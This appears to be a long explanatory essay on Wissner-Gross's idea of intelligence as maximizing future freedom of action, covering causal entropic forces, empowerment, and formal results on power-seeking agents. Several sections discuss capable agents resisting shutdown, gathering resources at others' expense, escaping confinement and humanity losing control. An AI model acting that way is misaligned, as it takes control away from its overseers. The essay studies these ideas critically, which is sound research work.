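# Wissner-Gross's "Engines of Freedom": intelligence as maximizing future freedom of action

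## The essay and its argument

*Engines of Freedom* is an essay of three printed pages that the physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross wrote for the website Edge in 2015. It claims that intelligent machines, like intelligent people, will try to keep as many futures open to themselves as they can, and that this drive should make them kind. The essay builds on a physics paper, *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), in which Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer postulated a force that pushes physical systems toward states with more possible futures.

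Wissner-Gross earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 2007. Edge's biography of him lists posts at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab, and describes him as president of Gemedy, a company that makes intelligent systems. According to his website, he is now founder and chief scientist of the company Physical Superintelligence, invests in technology firms, co-hosts a podcast and writes a newsletter.

Edge belongs to the literary agent John Brockman, who each year put one question to a large circle of scientists, writers and artists and published their answers online and then as a book. The question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" It drew 186 answers, which fill 541 pages in the book edition, by the count of MIRI (2015), in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced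 AI.)

Brockman explained in his introduction that he posed the 2015 question because the old philosophical debate over whether computers can "really" think had given way to a practical one about how to deal with the systems people were building. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence and the astronomer Martin Rees on existential risk, and he quoted Stephen Hawking, who had warned a few weeks earlier that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Another contributor, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, began his answer, *2014—A Turning Point in AI and Robotics* (2015), with the billions of dollars that large corporations had just invested in the field.

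Brockman then asked what the machines themselves might be thinking about, and whether people and AIs would include each other in their "circles of empathy". Wissner-Gross answers that the machines will think about "how to improve their futures by making themselves freer", and that their empathy will extend to us. Omohundro recalled that the contributors had not seen one another's answers before they sent in their own, so Wissner-Gross was not replying to the gloomier entries in the collection.

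### The argument step by step

Laid out in order, the essay's reasoning goes like this:

1. Research in several sciences suggests that much of the behaviour that looks intelligent may be no more than the outward, physical form of a drive to maximize future freedom of action, meaning the range of different futures that an agent can still bring about from where it stands.
2. Tools serve this drive. A robot with a tool in its hand can change its surroundings in ways that it could not manage without one, so more futures lie within its reach, and an intelligent robot will realize this.
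3. Technology has done the same for humanity. Farming let people spread out in new patterns and live at higher densities, and the engines of the Industrial Revolutions gave them speed and strength. AI will work out all the remaining ways to increase freedom of action that the laws of physics allow.
4. Machines with this drive should have great empathy for people and should avoid destroying things.
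5. For safety's sake, designers should still consider building machines that maximize humanity's future freedom of action in place of their own.
6. Financial markets offer a preview of life with such machines. Wealth is more or less a measure of freedom, so freedom-seeking programs turn up in trading early, and the rules that society makes for them there may become a pattern for rules on AI in general.

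Almost all of the argument depends on the drive in step 1, which Wissner-Gross introduces tentatively: research "has suggested" that behaviour "may" express it. By step 3 he writes without qualification that the machines "will" compute our remaining freedoms. He does not name the research, though his own paper with Freer is the obvious candidate.

The history in step 3 supports the argument less than it seems to. Wissner-Gross writes that technological revolutions have always increased freedom "along some physical dimension", but nearly any invention does that while reducing freedom along another. Farming, for example, allowed denser settlement but tied people to their fields. A drive to maximize freedom of action has to be about total freedom. Even if all inventions had increased the total, that would not show that people made them in order to be freer.

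Wissner-Gross writes about trading from experience. He and Freer published a paper on statistical arbitrage in 2010 and hold a 2014 patent on a system for trading securities. He observes that people nearly always try out new AI algorithms on the markets early on, and he thinks this is no coincidence. The desire for money could explain it, but he has already said that money is freedom, so it is hard to think of an observation about traders that would count against his argument.

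### Open futures, entropy and goals

Future freedom of action is a slightly odd quantity because it ignores whether the futures are any good. Suppose a man steps outside to pick up a parcel and the door locks behind him. If his key is in his pocket, he can spend the evening in as many ways as before, including cooking, sleeping, or going to the cinema and coming back. If the key is on the kitchen table, he can still walk around the block or ring a neighbour's bell, but he can't do anything that requires getting back inside, at least until he finds a locksmith. Nothing bad has happened to him yet, and he may even have wanted a walk, but his future freedom of action has shrunk because there are fewer ways he can spend the evening.

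How much it has shrunk depends on how far ahead we look. The key makes hardly any difference over the next ten seconds, but it matters a great deal over the whole night. This distance into the future is the time horizon, which Wissner-Gross and Freer write as τ.

Physicists and information theorists use entropy to measure a range of possibilities. *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (Physics Today, 2013) explained it as a measure of how many internal arrangements a system can have. Entropy also depends on how evenly the probability is spread across the possibilities. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum covers all of them. If the man's evening could go eight equally likely ways, its entropy is 3 bits, which means that three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle which evening he had. If four of the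 eight drop out and the rest stay equally likely, the entropy falls to 2 bits. If all eight remain possible but one is 93 percent likely and the others are 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.56 bits, less than that of a coin toss, because he is nearly certain to have the same evening. Causal path entropy, the quantity in Wissner-Gross's 2013 paper, applies this kind of measure to the paths that a system might follow from its present state up to the time horizon.

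Entropy and freedom of action are closely related, but they can differ because entropy describes what might happen, while freedom of action concerns what an agent can bring about. A man adrift in a storm, for example, faces many possible outcomes but has almost no control over which one occurs.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The man outside his door wants his key only because it will get him dinner and a bed. An option-maximizer is an agent whose only aim is to keep as many futures open as possible, so it would want the key even if it never had any plans for using it. When Inside Science reported on Entropica, the software that Wissner-Gross built around the idea, it quoted the claim that this form of AI needs no "explicit specification of a goal". By this definition, however, such a program does have a final goal, because it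 is built to keep futures open.

The key, though, helps the man whether he wants to cook, sleep or burgle the flat upstairs. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro made the corresponding point about machines. A capable system whose only goal is to win at chess will still tend to resist being switched off and to gather resources, unless its designers take steps against this, because it can't win games while it is off. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some means, such as survival, resources and open options, help with so many final goals that most capable agents will pursue them. He also proposed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together, these theses imply that a very intelligent machine could have a goal of no value to people and still try to survive and keep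 its options open. So Omohundro and Bostrom expect much the same behaviour as Wissner-Gross does, but they find it alarming.

### Three claims that the essay runs together

The essay claims that intelligence *is* option-maximizing, that intelligent agents will in fact keep their options open, and that agents that do so will treat people well. It moves among these claims without distinguishing them. They need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others, as the contributors to the Edge collection in effect did.

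Wissner-Gross's claim that intelligence maximizes options is a theory of what intelligence is, and he has stated it with varying confidence. The abstract of the 2013 paper offers "a first step" toward a formal link between intelligence and entropy. In a talk later that year, *A new equation for intelligence*, he said that tool use, walking upright and social cooperation "all follow from a single equation". *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) similarly treats motivation in living systems as the maximization of entropy under constraints. But the AI researcher Joscha Bach flatly rejected this sort of view in his own answer for Edge, which MIRI excerpted. For Bach, intelligence is "a toolbox to reach a given goal" and does not include motives. He argues that people want power and self-preservation because they descend from primates, and that artificial minds will start out with the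 motives of whoever uses them.

Even if Bach is right, intelligent agents might still keep their options open, because options are useful whatever the goal. This prediction about behaviour does not depend on any theory of what intelligence is. The computer scientist Danny Hillis made a version of it in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), writing that thinking machines will be "hungry for power—both physical and computational". The roboticist Joshua Bongard thought more depended on the instructions engineers give. In his answer, also among MIRI's excerpts, a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt is useful and dull, while a machine told to "survive, reproduce, and improve" would probably leave humans very little time.

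It matters a good deal whether a machine keeps options open for their own sake or as a means to something else, because the difference could affect how it treats you. The man with the key eventually goes inside, eats one of the many dinners he could have had, and falls asleep. He gives up his other options because he only wanted them as a means to things like these. An option-maximizer gives up an option only to gain or protect others.

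If intelligence is option-maximizing, any machine worth calling intelligent will keep its options open, but this doesn't tell us how it will treat people. Hillis expected machines to hunger for power and compared them to governments and corporations, whose goals drift away from what their designers intended. The physicist Dirk Helbing, in another of the excerpts, thought that intelligent machines would probably learn to cooperate and consider others, but he didn't base this on a drive for freedom. To conclude that an option-maximizing machine will be kind, Wissner-Gross needs extra premises about what people are worth to it. One of them is that empathy will help machines with "goals that require collaboration with us". This premise is strange for an agent with a single goal, and fits much better with a machine that has other goals and wants its options as a means to them.

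### What Wissner-Gross says now

Wissner-Gross has since changed his account of intelligence, though he has not entirely given up the old one. In *How to Compress AI Timelines*, a post in his newsletter The Innermost Loop, he writes that intelligence is compression: "Not something like compression. The same thing." The post appears to date from July 2026, because it describes a paper by the AI company Anthropic as that month's news, and Axios (2026) covered the paper on July 6 in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*. His reasoning goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s held that the best predictions come from the shortest computer program that reproduces all the data observed so far. On this view, predicting well and compressing well are the same thing.

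At the end of the post, Wissner-Gross returns to the force that he and Freer "once proposed". He combines it with Solomonoff's theory in the slogan "Compress the past to expand the future", writing that the theory is about the past and the force is about the future.

It is not clear that the two claims fit together. If intelligence is literally compression, then it is not literally a drive to maximize options, unless the two are somehow the same activity, and the post doesn't argue that they are. On a more charitable reading, compression is how a mind learns which futures it can reach, and the force makes it pursue them. But the drive is then a separate part, which an engineer might leave out, and this view is close to Bach's toolbox. *Solve Everything*, the book-length plan that Wissner-Gross published in 2026 with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, leans the same way. In announcing it, he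 writes that superintelligence is "no longer a question of if but of where we point it", which suggests that it has no direction of its own.

He still seems to believe in the force, though it is now only part of his definition of intelligence. It is harder to tell whether he still expects it to make machines kind, because he does not discuss this in the newsletter post.

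## Causal entropic forces: the equation, the simulations and the objections

A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because of entropy. Its long molecules have vastly more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling nearly always crumples them again. Physicists call this kind of pull an entropic force and write it as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature and S is the entropy of the system's present state. The gradient, ∇S, gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

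In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer keep the form of this equation but apply it to the future. The ordinary force depends on the arrangements that a system could have now, and theirs depends on the paths that it could follow up to the time horizon τ. They therefore replace S with the causal path entropy of the present state, X:

Sc(X, τ) = −kB Σ p ln p

This is the usual formula for entropy, with p as the probability that the system follows a particular path from X. (Real paths vary continuously, so the paper has an integral in place of the sum.) Boltzmann's constant, kB, only sets the units. The causal entropic force is then

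F = Tc ∇Sc(X, τ)

where Tc, the "causal path temperature", sets how hard the force pushes. The force vanishes in three cases. If the dynamics are the same everywhere, no state has better prospects than another. If τ shrinks to zero, there is no future to consider. And if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, each state has exactly one path ahead of it.

An agent in a corridor of five cells can step left, stay put or step right on each turn, but it can't walk through the end walls. From an end cell it can stay, which leaves two moves for the next turn, or step inward, which leaves three, so it has 5 paths over two turns. The neighbouring cell has 8 and the middle cell has 9. If all paths are equally likely, the entropies are ln 5, ln 8 and ln 9, or about 1.61, 2.08 and 2.20 (leaving out kB). The force therefore pushes the agent toward the middle, strongly at the end of the corridor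 and weakly further in. With a horizon of one turn, the middle cell and its neighbours have three paths each, so there is no push between them. If the ends of the corridor were joined to form a ring, every cell would have 9 paths over two turns and there would be no push anywhere.

### The box, the pole and Kappen's objection

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the simplest, the force drove a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, much as in the corridor. Under ordinary diffusion, only the particle's average position would drift toward the middle, while its most likely position would stay at the starting point.

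The second system was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and held it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that moving the pole to any other angle takes less energy from the upright position, so more futures are open from there. They say that whirling the pole round and round would reduce the variety of its possible momenta, because it would keep turning in one direction.

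They found interesting behaviour in all four systems when two conditions were met. The force had to be strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics, which for the cart means lifting the pole. The time horizon also had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that by the paper's own definition there should be no force on the particle or the cart at all. He reasons that the random kicks, which supply all the uncertainty in these systems, are equally varied everywhere. Each sequence of kicks produces exactly one path, so every starting state has the same number of paths. On the ring, for example, three possible moves followed by three more always make nine paths. Starting with the pole upright rather than hanging may spread the paths further apart, but it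 doesn't increase their number.

In the corridor, the push exists only because the walls take moves away. But according to Kappen, the walls in the simulations are elastic, so that particles bounce off them. Imagine a loop of ribbon pressed flat, with five cells on the front and five on the back. An agent that reaches one end goes round the fold and returns along the other side, and to someone watching from above it seems to bounce. The ribbon is a ring, though, so every cell has 9 paths again and the push toward the middle disappears. (This treats the front and the back as different places. That is fair here, because the paths in the paper record a particle's momentum as well as its position, and a bounce reverses the momentum.)

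Kappen allows that there could be a force if the walls absorbed particles, but it would come entirely from the walls. Wissner-Gross and Freer write that paths outside the allowed region have probability zero, which could describe walls that absorb particles or walls that reflect them. Kappen also points out that the path entropy becomes infinite if time is continuous. Comparing the system's motion with a reference motion could fix this, and the resulting quantity might produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference.

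Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply. Kappen's argument looks sound for the definition as they wrote it, so it is hard to say what drove the particle and the cart. Perhaps their program in effect measured how widely the paths spread out, which does depend on where the paths start. A programmer who tried to rebuild their particle-in-a-box experiment could not reproduce it reliably, but blamed an error in the new code. The attempt is therefore weak evidence either way.

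### The tool and cooperation puzzles

The other two simulations imitate tests that researchers have given to animals. In the tool puzzle, a small disc sits inside a tube that is too narrow for a large disc to enter, and a second small disc lies outside. The force acts on the large disc. In the simulation, the large disc knocked the second small disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around.

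In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sit in separate compartments, each of which also contains a handle. A string joins the handles and runs round a bar that carries a target object. Pulling both ends of the string at once moves the object far more effectively than pulling one, and the discs start out of line with each other, so their timing matters. A separate force acted on each disc. The discs lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the object within reach.

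Kappen thinks these two examples might escape his objection if some of the moving parts are hidden, because his proof assumes that the observer sees the system's full state. But Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention this condition, and they write that they measure the diversity of paths over all the system's degrees of freedom, so this defence would be hard for them to use.

A commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, complained that the experimenters let the discs settle and then labelled them "a hand, a tool and a piece of food". This is a little unfair, because Wissner-Gross and Freer based the layout on real experiments with chimpanzees and crows. Still, the labels make the discs seem more like the animals than they are. A crow pokes a stick into a tube because it wants the food, whereas the large disc frees the trapped disc because a loose disc has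 more possible paths than a stuck one, and it would do so whatever the trapped disc represented. The commenter adds that much of a creature's intelligence would lie in choosing what to maximize, which the experimenters did themselves.

Wissner-Gross and Freer say they solved the puzzles "using only a simple physical process", but the simulations also need a computer to work out the disc's possible futures. They suggest that a real agent could do this by sampling futures from a learned model of its world. That sounds plausible, but an agent that has a good model of its world and can run it forward repeatedly already has a large part of what most people mean by intelligence.

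### What Wissner-Gross claimed for it

In the paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer write only that their results "suggest" a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour and that the force "might" be the basis for one. On the day the paper appeared, Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* quoted Wissner-Gross describing it as "a grand unified theory of intelligence". In his talk that November, he called the equation probably "the closest equivalent to an E = mc²" for intelligence that he had seen. He also suggested that intelligence may emerge from an urge to take control of all possible futures, the reverse of the order in films about megalomaniac computers.

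In the talk, Wissner-Gross tried to explain how goals could arise from this urge. A traveller goes through a tunnel, where there is little choice of route, to reach the many places on the other side, and an investor ties up money now to have more of it later. This is a decent account of intermediate goals, but not of final ones.

In a video shown during the talk, Entropica plays Pong against itself, keeps a social network connected and sends a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal. The narrator says that it could "even earn money trading stocks", but the video shows one simulated stock whose price moves up and down within a range, so buying low and selling high is not hard to discover. In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross described an earlier version in which an agent on a pogo stick found that it could "break" the simulation by bouncing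 in a particular way. He compared this to an AI trying to escape from confinement.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernie Davis attacked the work in the New Yorker. According to *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), by the science writer Philip Ball, they complained that Wissner-Gross and Freer had made up their physics, since real particles show no sign of looking ahead, and that Wissner-Gross claimed far too much for the work. Ball defended the invented force, writing that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed some other rule and learn from the answer. Davis replied that physicists may like a short equation that yields something like intelligence, but he and Marcus wanted explanatory or computational power and cared very little about brevity.

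Ball then watched the Entropica video and took back part of his defence. He found the video "rather over the top", and asked whether the software had really made money and what its tool use could possibly do for agriculture. He still thought the paper was sober and interesting. His judgement seems right for the simulations, but he is a bit generous in calling the paper modest, because Wissner-Gross and Freer end it by proposing new physical measures of wealth and of the sophistication of planetary ecosystems.

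### The evidence from Go

Wissner-Gross also appeals to the board game Go. He and Freer wrote in 2013 that programs had started to beat human players by "maximizing accessible future game states", and he said in the talk that the best programs try to maximize their future options. This would be good independent evidence, because the programmers only wanted to win. But he told io9 that the programs choose the move that "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins", which is a different rule. Suppose one move leaves ten ways for the game to continue, nine of them wins, and another leaves a thousand, half of them wins. An option-maximizer would play the second move, but the programs he described to io9 would play the first. They examine many futures in order to reach a goal their programmers gave them, and a player who is ahead will often do best to limit how the game can continue.

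The same was true of later programs. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate the chance of winning from each position. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, using the winner of each game as its training signal.

### Empowerment, an older measure of options

The physicist Enrique Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, wrote that he had published Wissner-Gross and Freer's main relations in 2004, in a model of particles that form an elastic body. He put the two sets of formulas side by side, and they do look alike. But his sums run over a system's possible states rather than its possible paths, and they contain no time horizon.

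Empowerment is a much closer relative. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the channel capacity from actions to later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(S; A), where I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

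H(S) is the entropy of the later reading S, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action A. The difference, I, is the information the action carries into the reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

In the corridor, where every move succeeds, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can choose to be in after two turns. It can reach three cells from the end, four from the next cell and five from the middle, which gives 1.58, 2 and 2.32 bits, so the middle again scores highest. But if the floor slid the agent about at random, whatever it chose to do, the path entropy could be as high as before while the empowerment would be zero. Empowerment therefore fits the phrase "future freedom of action" better than Wissner-Gross's own equation does.

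Salge and colleagues trace the idea to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who wrote, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." They hoped it would unify drives as different as making money, staying healthy and becoming the leader of a gang. They also noted that the 2013 paper proposes a very similar principle but bases it on thermodynamics, whereas they base theirs on evolution and psychology. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter from a group that worked with Polani called the two concepts "essentially identical".

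Work on empowerment also gives better support to some of Wissner-Gross's claims. Salge and colleagues put empowerment-driven agents in a block world modelled on Minecraft. The agents rebuilt their surroundings to suit their bodies and dealt with hazards, which is roughly what *Engines of Freedom* predicts for robots with tools. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum by maximizing empowerment, without external reward. They show that empowerment depends on how sensitive a system's future is to small actions. This sensitivity can vary from place to place even when the noise doesn't, so Kappen's objection does not apply. Their general formula also covers a variant of causal entropic forcing in which the agent gives the system a kick at the start.

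### Later entropy models

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, applied path entropy to groups. In their simplest case, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four options and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which. Mann and Garnett make all five final options equally likely for each agent and average over the two possible arrangements. By their formula, all eight agents choose the same door about 17 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if each tossed a coin. More elaborate versions of the model reproduce a known pattern in animal groups, in which an individual's chance of picking an option is roughly proportional to the share of others who have already picked it.

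The result is neat, but the calculation gives each agent a four-in-five chance of taking the richer door even though no agent knows which door that is. Mann and Garnett suppose that evolution produced social habits that tend to maximize entropy, not that animals calculate it. Their model makes more sense as a description of those habits than as a method for making decisions.

*Causal Entropic Forces* also inspired work on how groups form patterns. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (2017), simulated agents sample hypothetical future paths, try to keep many future paths open, and arrange themselves into chains and more complex structures. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, got long chains from agents with no foresight, so foresight may not explain the chains in the 2017 simulations. His agents step at random into empty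 neighbouring squares and stay put while they touch at least two others. They form a cluster that spans the grid when they fill about 46 percent of it, compared with about 59 percent for agents placed at random that never move.

Goal-directed behaviour is harder to produce, and Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) give the most impressive example of it in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Their agents maximize the entropy of their future actions and states and receive no other reward. One agent lived in four rooms with a little food in each and lost energy at every step. It roamed all the rooms, but headed straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and an agent that moved at random soon starved. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle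 and Active Inference*, found similar switching between feeding and exploring in agents that can't observe their whole environment.

These agents avoid death because their designers represent it as a state in which nothing further can happen, so its future entropy is zero. But Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that when an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and entropy rises, so a pure entropy-maximizer should favour death. Kiefer thinks sensible behaviour requires maximizing entropy under the constraint that the agent continues to exist. His argument seems to apply even more directly to causal path entropy, because Wissner-Gross and Freer measure it over the whole system, and the scattered pieces of a robot have far more possible paths than the intact robot did. The problem never arose in their simulations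 because the discs could not break. Anyone who built a real machine on this principle would have to specify which part of the world is the agent and require that it survive, which is quite close to giving it a goal.

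## Keeping options open as a means to other goals

Omohundro's chess-playing machine would protect its options only in order to win. So if a capable agent keeps its options open, the drive for options may have made it intelligent, or it may be an intelligent agent that has worked out that options will help it reach some other goal.

Wissner-Gross thinks the drive to keep options open comes before intelligence. He told io9 that we "may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong", and suggested redefining artificial general intelligence as a physical effect of a process that tries to avoid confinement.

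Wissner-Gross's evidence is equally consistent with intelligence leading agents to keep their options open, rather than the reverse. If capable agents usually keep their options open in pursuit of their goals, then an agent that does so is more likely to be capable, even if no agent has ever wanted options for their own sake. Similarly, people who save money tend to be good at planning, but it would be odd to conclude that saving gave them that ability. The 2013 simulations can't be used to settle which explanation is right, because they had foresight built in.

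### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked when agents with goals would keep their options open. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards). The world has a finite number of states. On each turn the agent sees which state it is in and picks an action, which takes it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a score, and the agent collects the score of every state it visits. Each score is multiplied by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every turn of delay, so later scores count for less. An optimal agent earns the highest total possible.

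To describe what such agents do when we don't know their goals, Turner and colleagues defined the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the score of s itself, V is the highest total an agent could earn starting from s, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that score. The fraction in front converts the total to a per-turn figure, so that a patient agent doesn't look powerful just because it adds up more turns.

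Suppose we draw each state's score independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent receives the same score forever, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, it will take the better one. The chance that both scores fall below some number x is x², so the better score averages 2/3. With three such states the average is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1).

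An option adds less to a patient agent's POWER if the agent can't stay in the state it leads to. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, from which it must return immediately. The POWER of its position is close to 2/3 if the agent is very impatient, but only about 7/12 if it is very patient.

Unlike entropy, POWER levels off as the number of choices grows. Going from 1,000 equally likely choices to 2,000 adds one bit of entropy, as much as going from one choice to two. But it raises POWER by only about 0.0005, because the best of 1,000 random scores is already close to the maximum. An agent with a goal of this kind therefore soon has little reason to seek more options, while an option-maximizer has as much reason to double its options as it did at the start.

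The main theorem rests on a counting argument. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with Pac-Man, who can turn left into a ghost and die, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If death scores 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he should turn left. If we swap the scores of death and the cherry, he should go for the cherry instead, and if we swap those of death and the apple, the apple. So every set of scores that favours dying has two rearrangements that favour staying alive.

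Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other action offers, and perhaps more. If the agent can reach the two regions only by these actions, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function's scores make the larger region the better choice as make the smaller one better. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Because these models usually represent shutdown as a dead end, a very patient agent will avoid it under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

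The theorem covers only optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world, and the original paper includes an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that agents be optimal. They require only that rearranging the settings of an agent's decision procedure could redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. An agent that picks outcomes at random meets this requirement, though one that always presses the same button does not. A Pac-Man that chose at random would end up with fruit two times in three. So heading for the larger set of futures isn't a reliable sign of intelligence, let alone its cause.

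### A hub with three rooms

In Pac-Man's maze, a typical agent with a goal and an option-maximizer both avoid the ghost. To tell them apart, we need a case where reaching the goal requires giving up options.

Suppose an agent is in a hub with doors to three rooms. It can stay in the hub indefinitely, but it can never leave a room once it enters. From the hub, the agent has four places where it can stay permanently (the hub and the three rooms), so the hub's POWER is 4/5. From a room it has only one, so each room's POWER is 1/2. Path entropy also ranks the hub above the rooms, because over two turns the agent can take seven paths from the hub but only one from a room.

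An option-maximizer will therefore stay at the hub forever, but an agent with a goal will go to whichever state its reward function scores highest. If the scores are random, that state is one of the rooms three times out of four. When the agent enters the room, its POWER drops from 4/5 to 1/2, but it loses nothing that it wanted. Turner and colleagues prove that very patient agents tend not to settle in any one particular state, whether that state is the hub or being switched off.

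If a fork before the hub offers a single dead end as the alternative, the option-maximizer always chooses the hub, and the agent with a random goal chooses it four times out of five. Someone who watched only this first choice would have trouble telling the two apart. A student who takes a broad range of subjects at school and then trains as a dentist behaves like the agent with a goal. An option-maximizer would put off choosing a career for as long as possible.

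### From the theorem to real machines

The theorem counts possible goals, which is far from enough to predict what any actual machine will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: power may be useful to many agents, those agents may pursue it, and they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

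The theorem allows for reward functions that give bank robbery a very low score, but it gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the scores. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap those numbers mathematically, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had the opposite values. Similarly, developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

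Thorstad also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how a modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless, or a sensible agent will see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. The second explanation seems right to me for agents with goals.

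An option-maximizer, though, has no reason to care that the states are alike. It will enter Dreamland if there are more paths there than in the world outside, even if those paths differ only in the order in which it counts sheep.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that most of the usual examples of convergent means, including resources and survival, are convergent. He imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires and asks what it would rationally choose. In a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, so knowing that one would bring it more resources doesn't help us predict its choice. He also notes that an agent may not pursue something useful if the drawbacks of pursuing it are too great. For example, he isn't trying to become a billionaire, though being one would help him.

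Gallow, though a sceptic about instrumental convergence, does find a bias toward choices that lead to more choices, which is the part of the thesis that *Engines of Freedom* relies on most. Suppose an agent will get one of five prizes. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It takes the first prize only if that prize is its favourite. If each prize is equally likely to be the favourite, the agent has a four in five chance of waiting on the first day.

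But a bias toward keeping options open can favor risking death, as another of Gallow's games shows. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent with random desires leans toward playing. The game is contrived, since in ordinary life the safe option usually leaves you with more choices.

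Gallow's second result is a bias toward leaving less to chance, and the third is that agents will often protect their current desires. The third result counts against Wissner-Gross's suggestion to io9 that an AI that keeps rewriting itself might end up maximizing its future possibilities. An agent at the hub that wants to be in the left-hand room has a good reason not to turn itself into an option-maximizer, because it would then never enter that room.

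The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. This argument applies fairly well to survival, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

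Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. In an example adapted from Tarsney, there are five possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other four equally likely. The other path lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/7, with 1/7 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the others should take the first path, because it can rule out the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 3/7 instead of 1/4.

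Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can be correct in every such case without more information about the agent's goals. This is a problem for any attempt to predict intelligent behaviour from a single score, such as path entropy.

His thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so many agents would make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. The thesis predicts much less when many agents compete and grabbing power is dangerous and rarely succeeds. Unfortunately, the machines we can safely test have little chance of near-absolute power, so the thesis is vaguest about them.

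### How often language models do it

Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model will do with real tools. Two studies from 2026 tested how models behaved when given tools.

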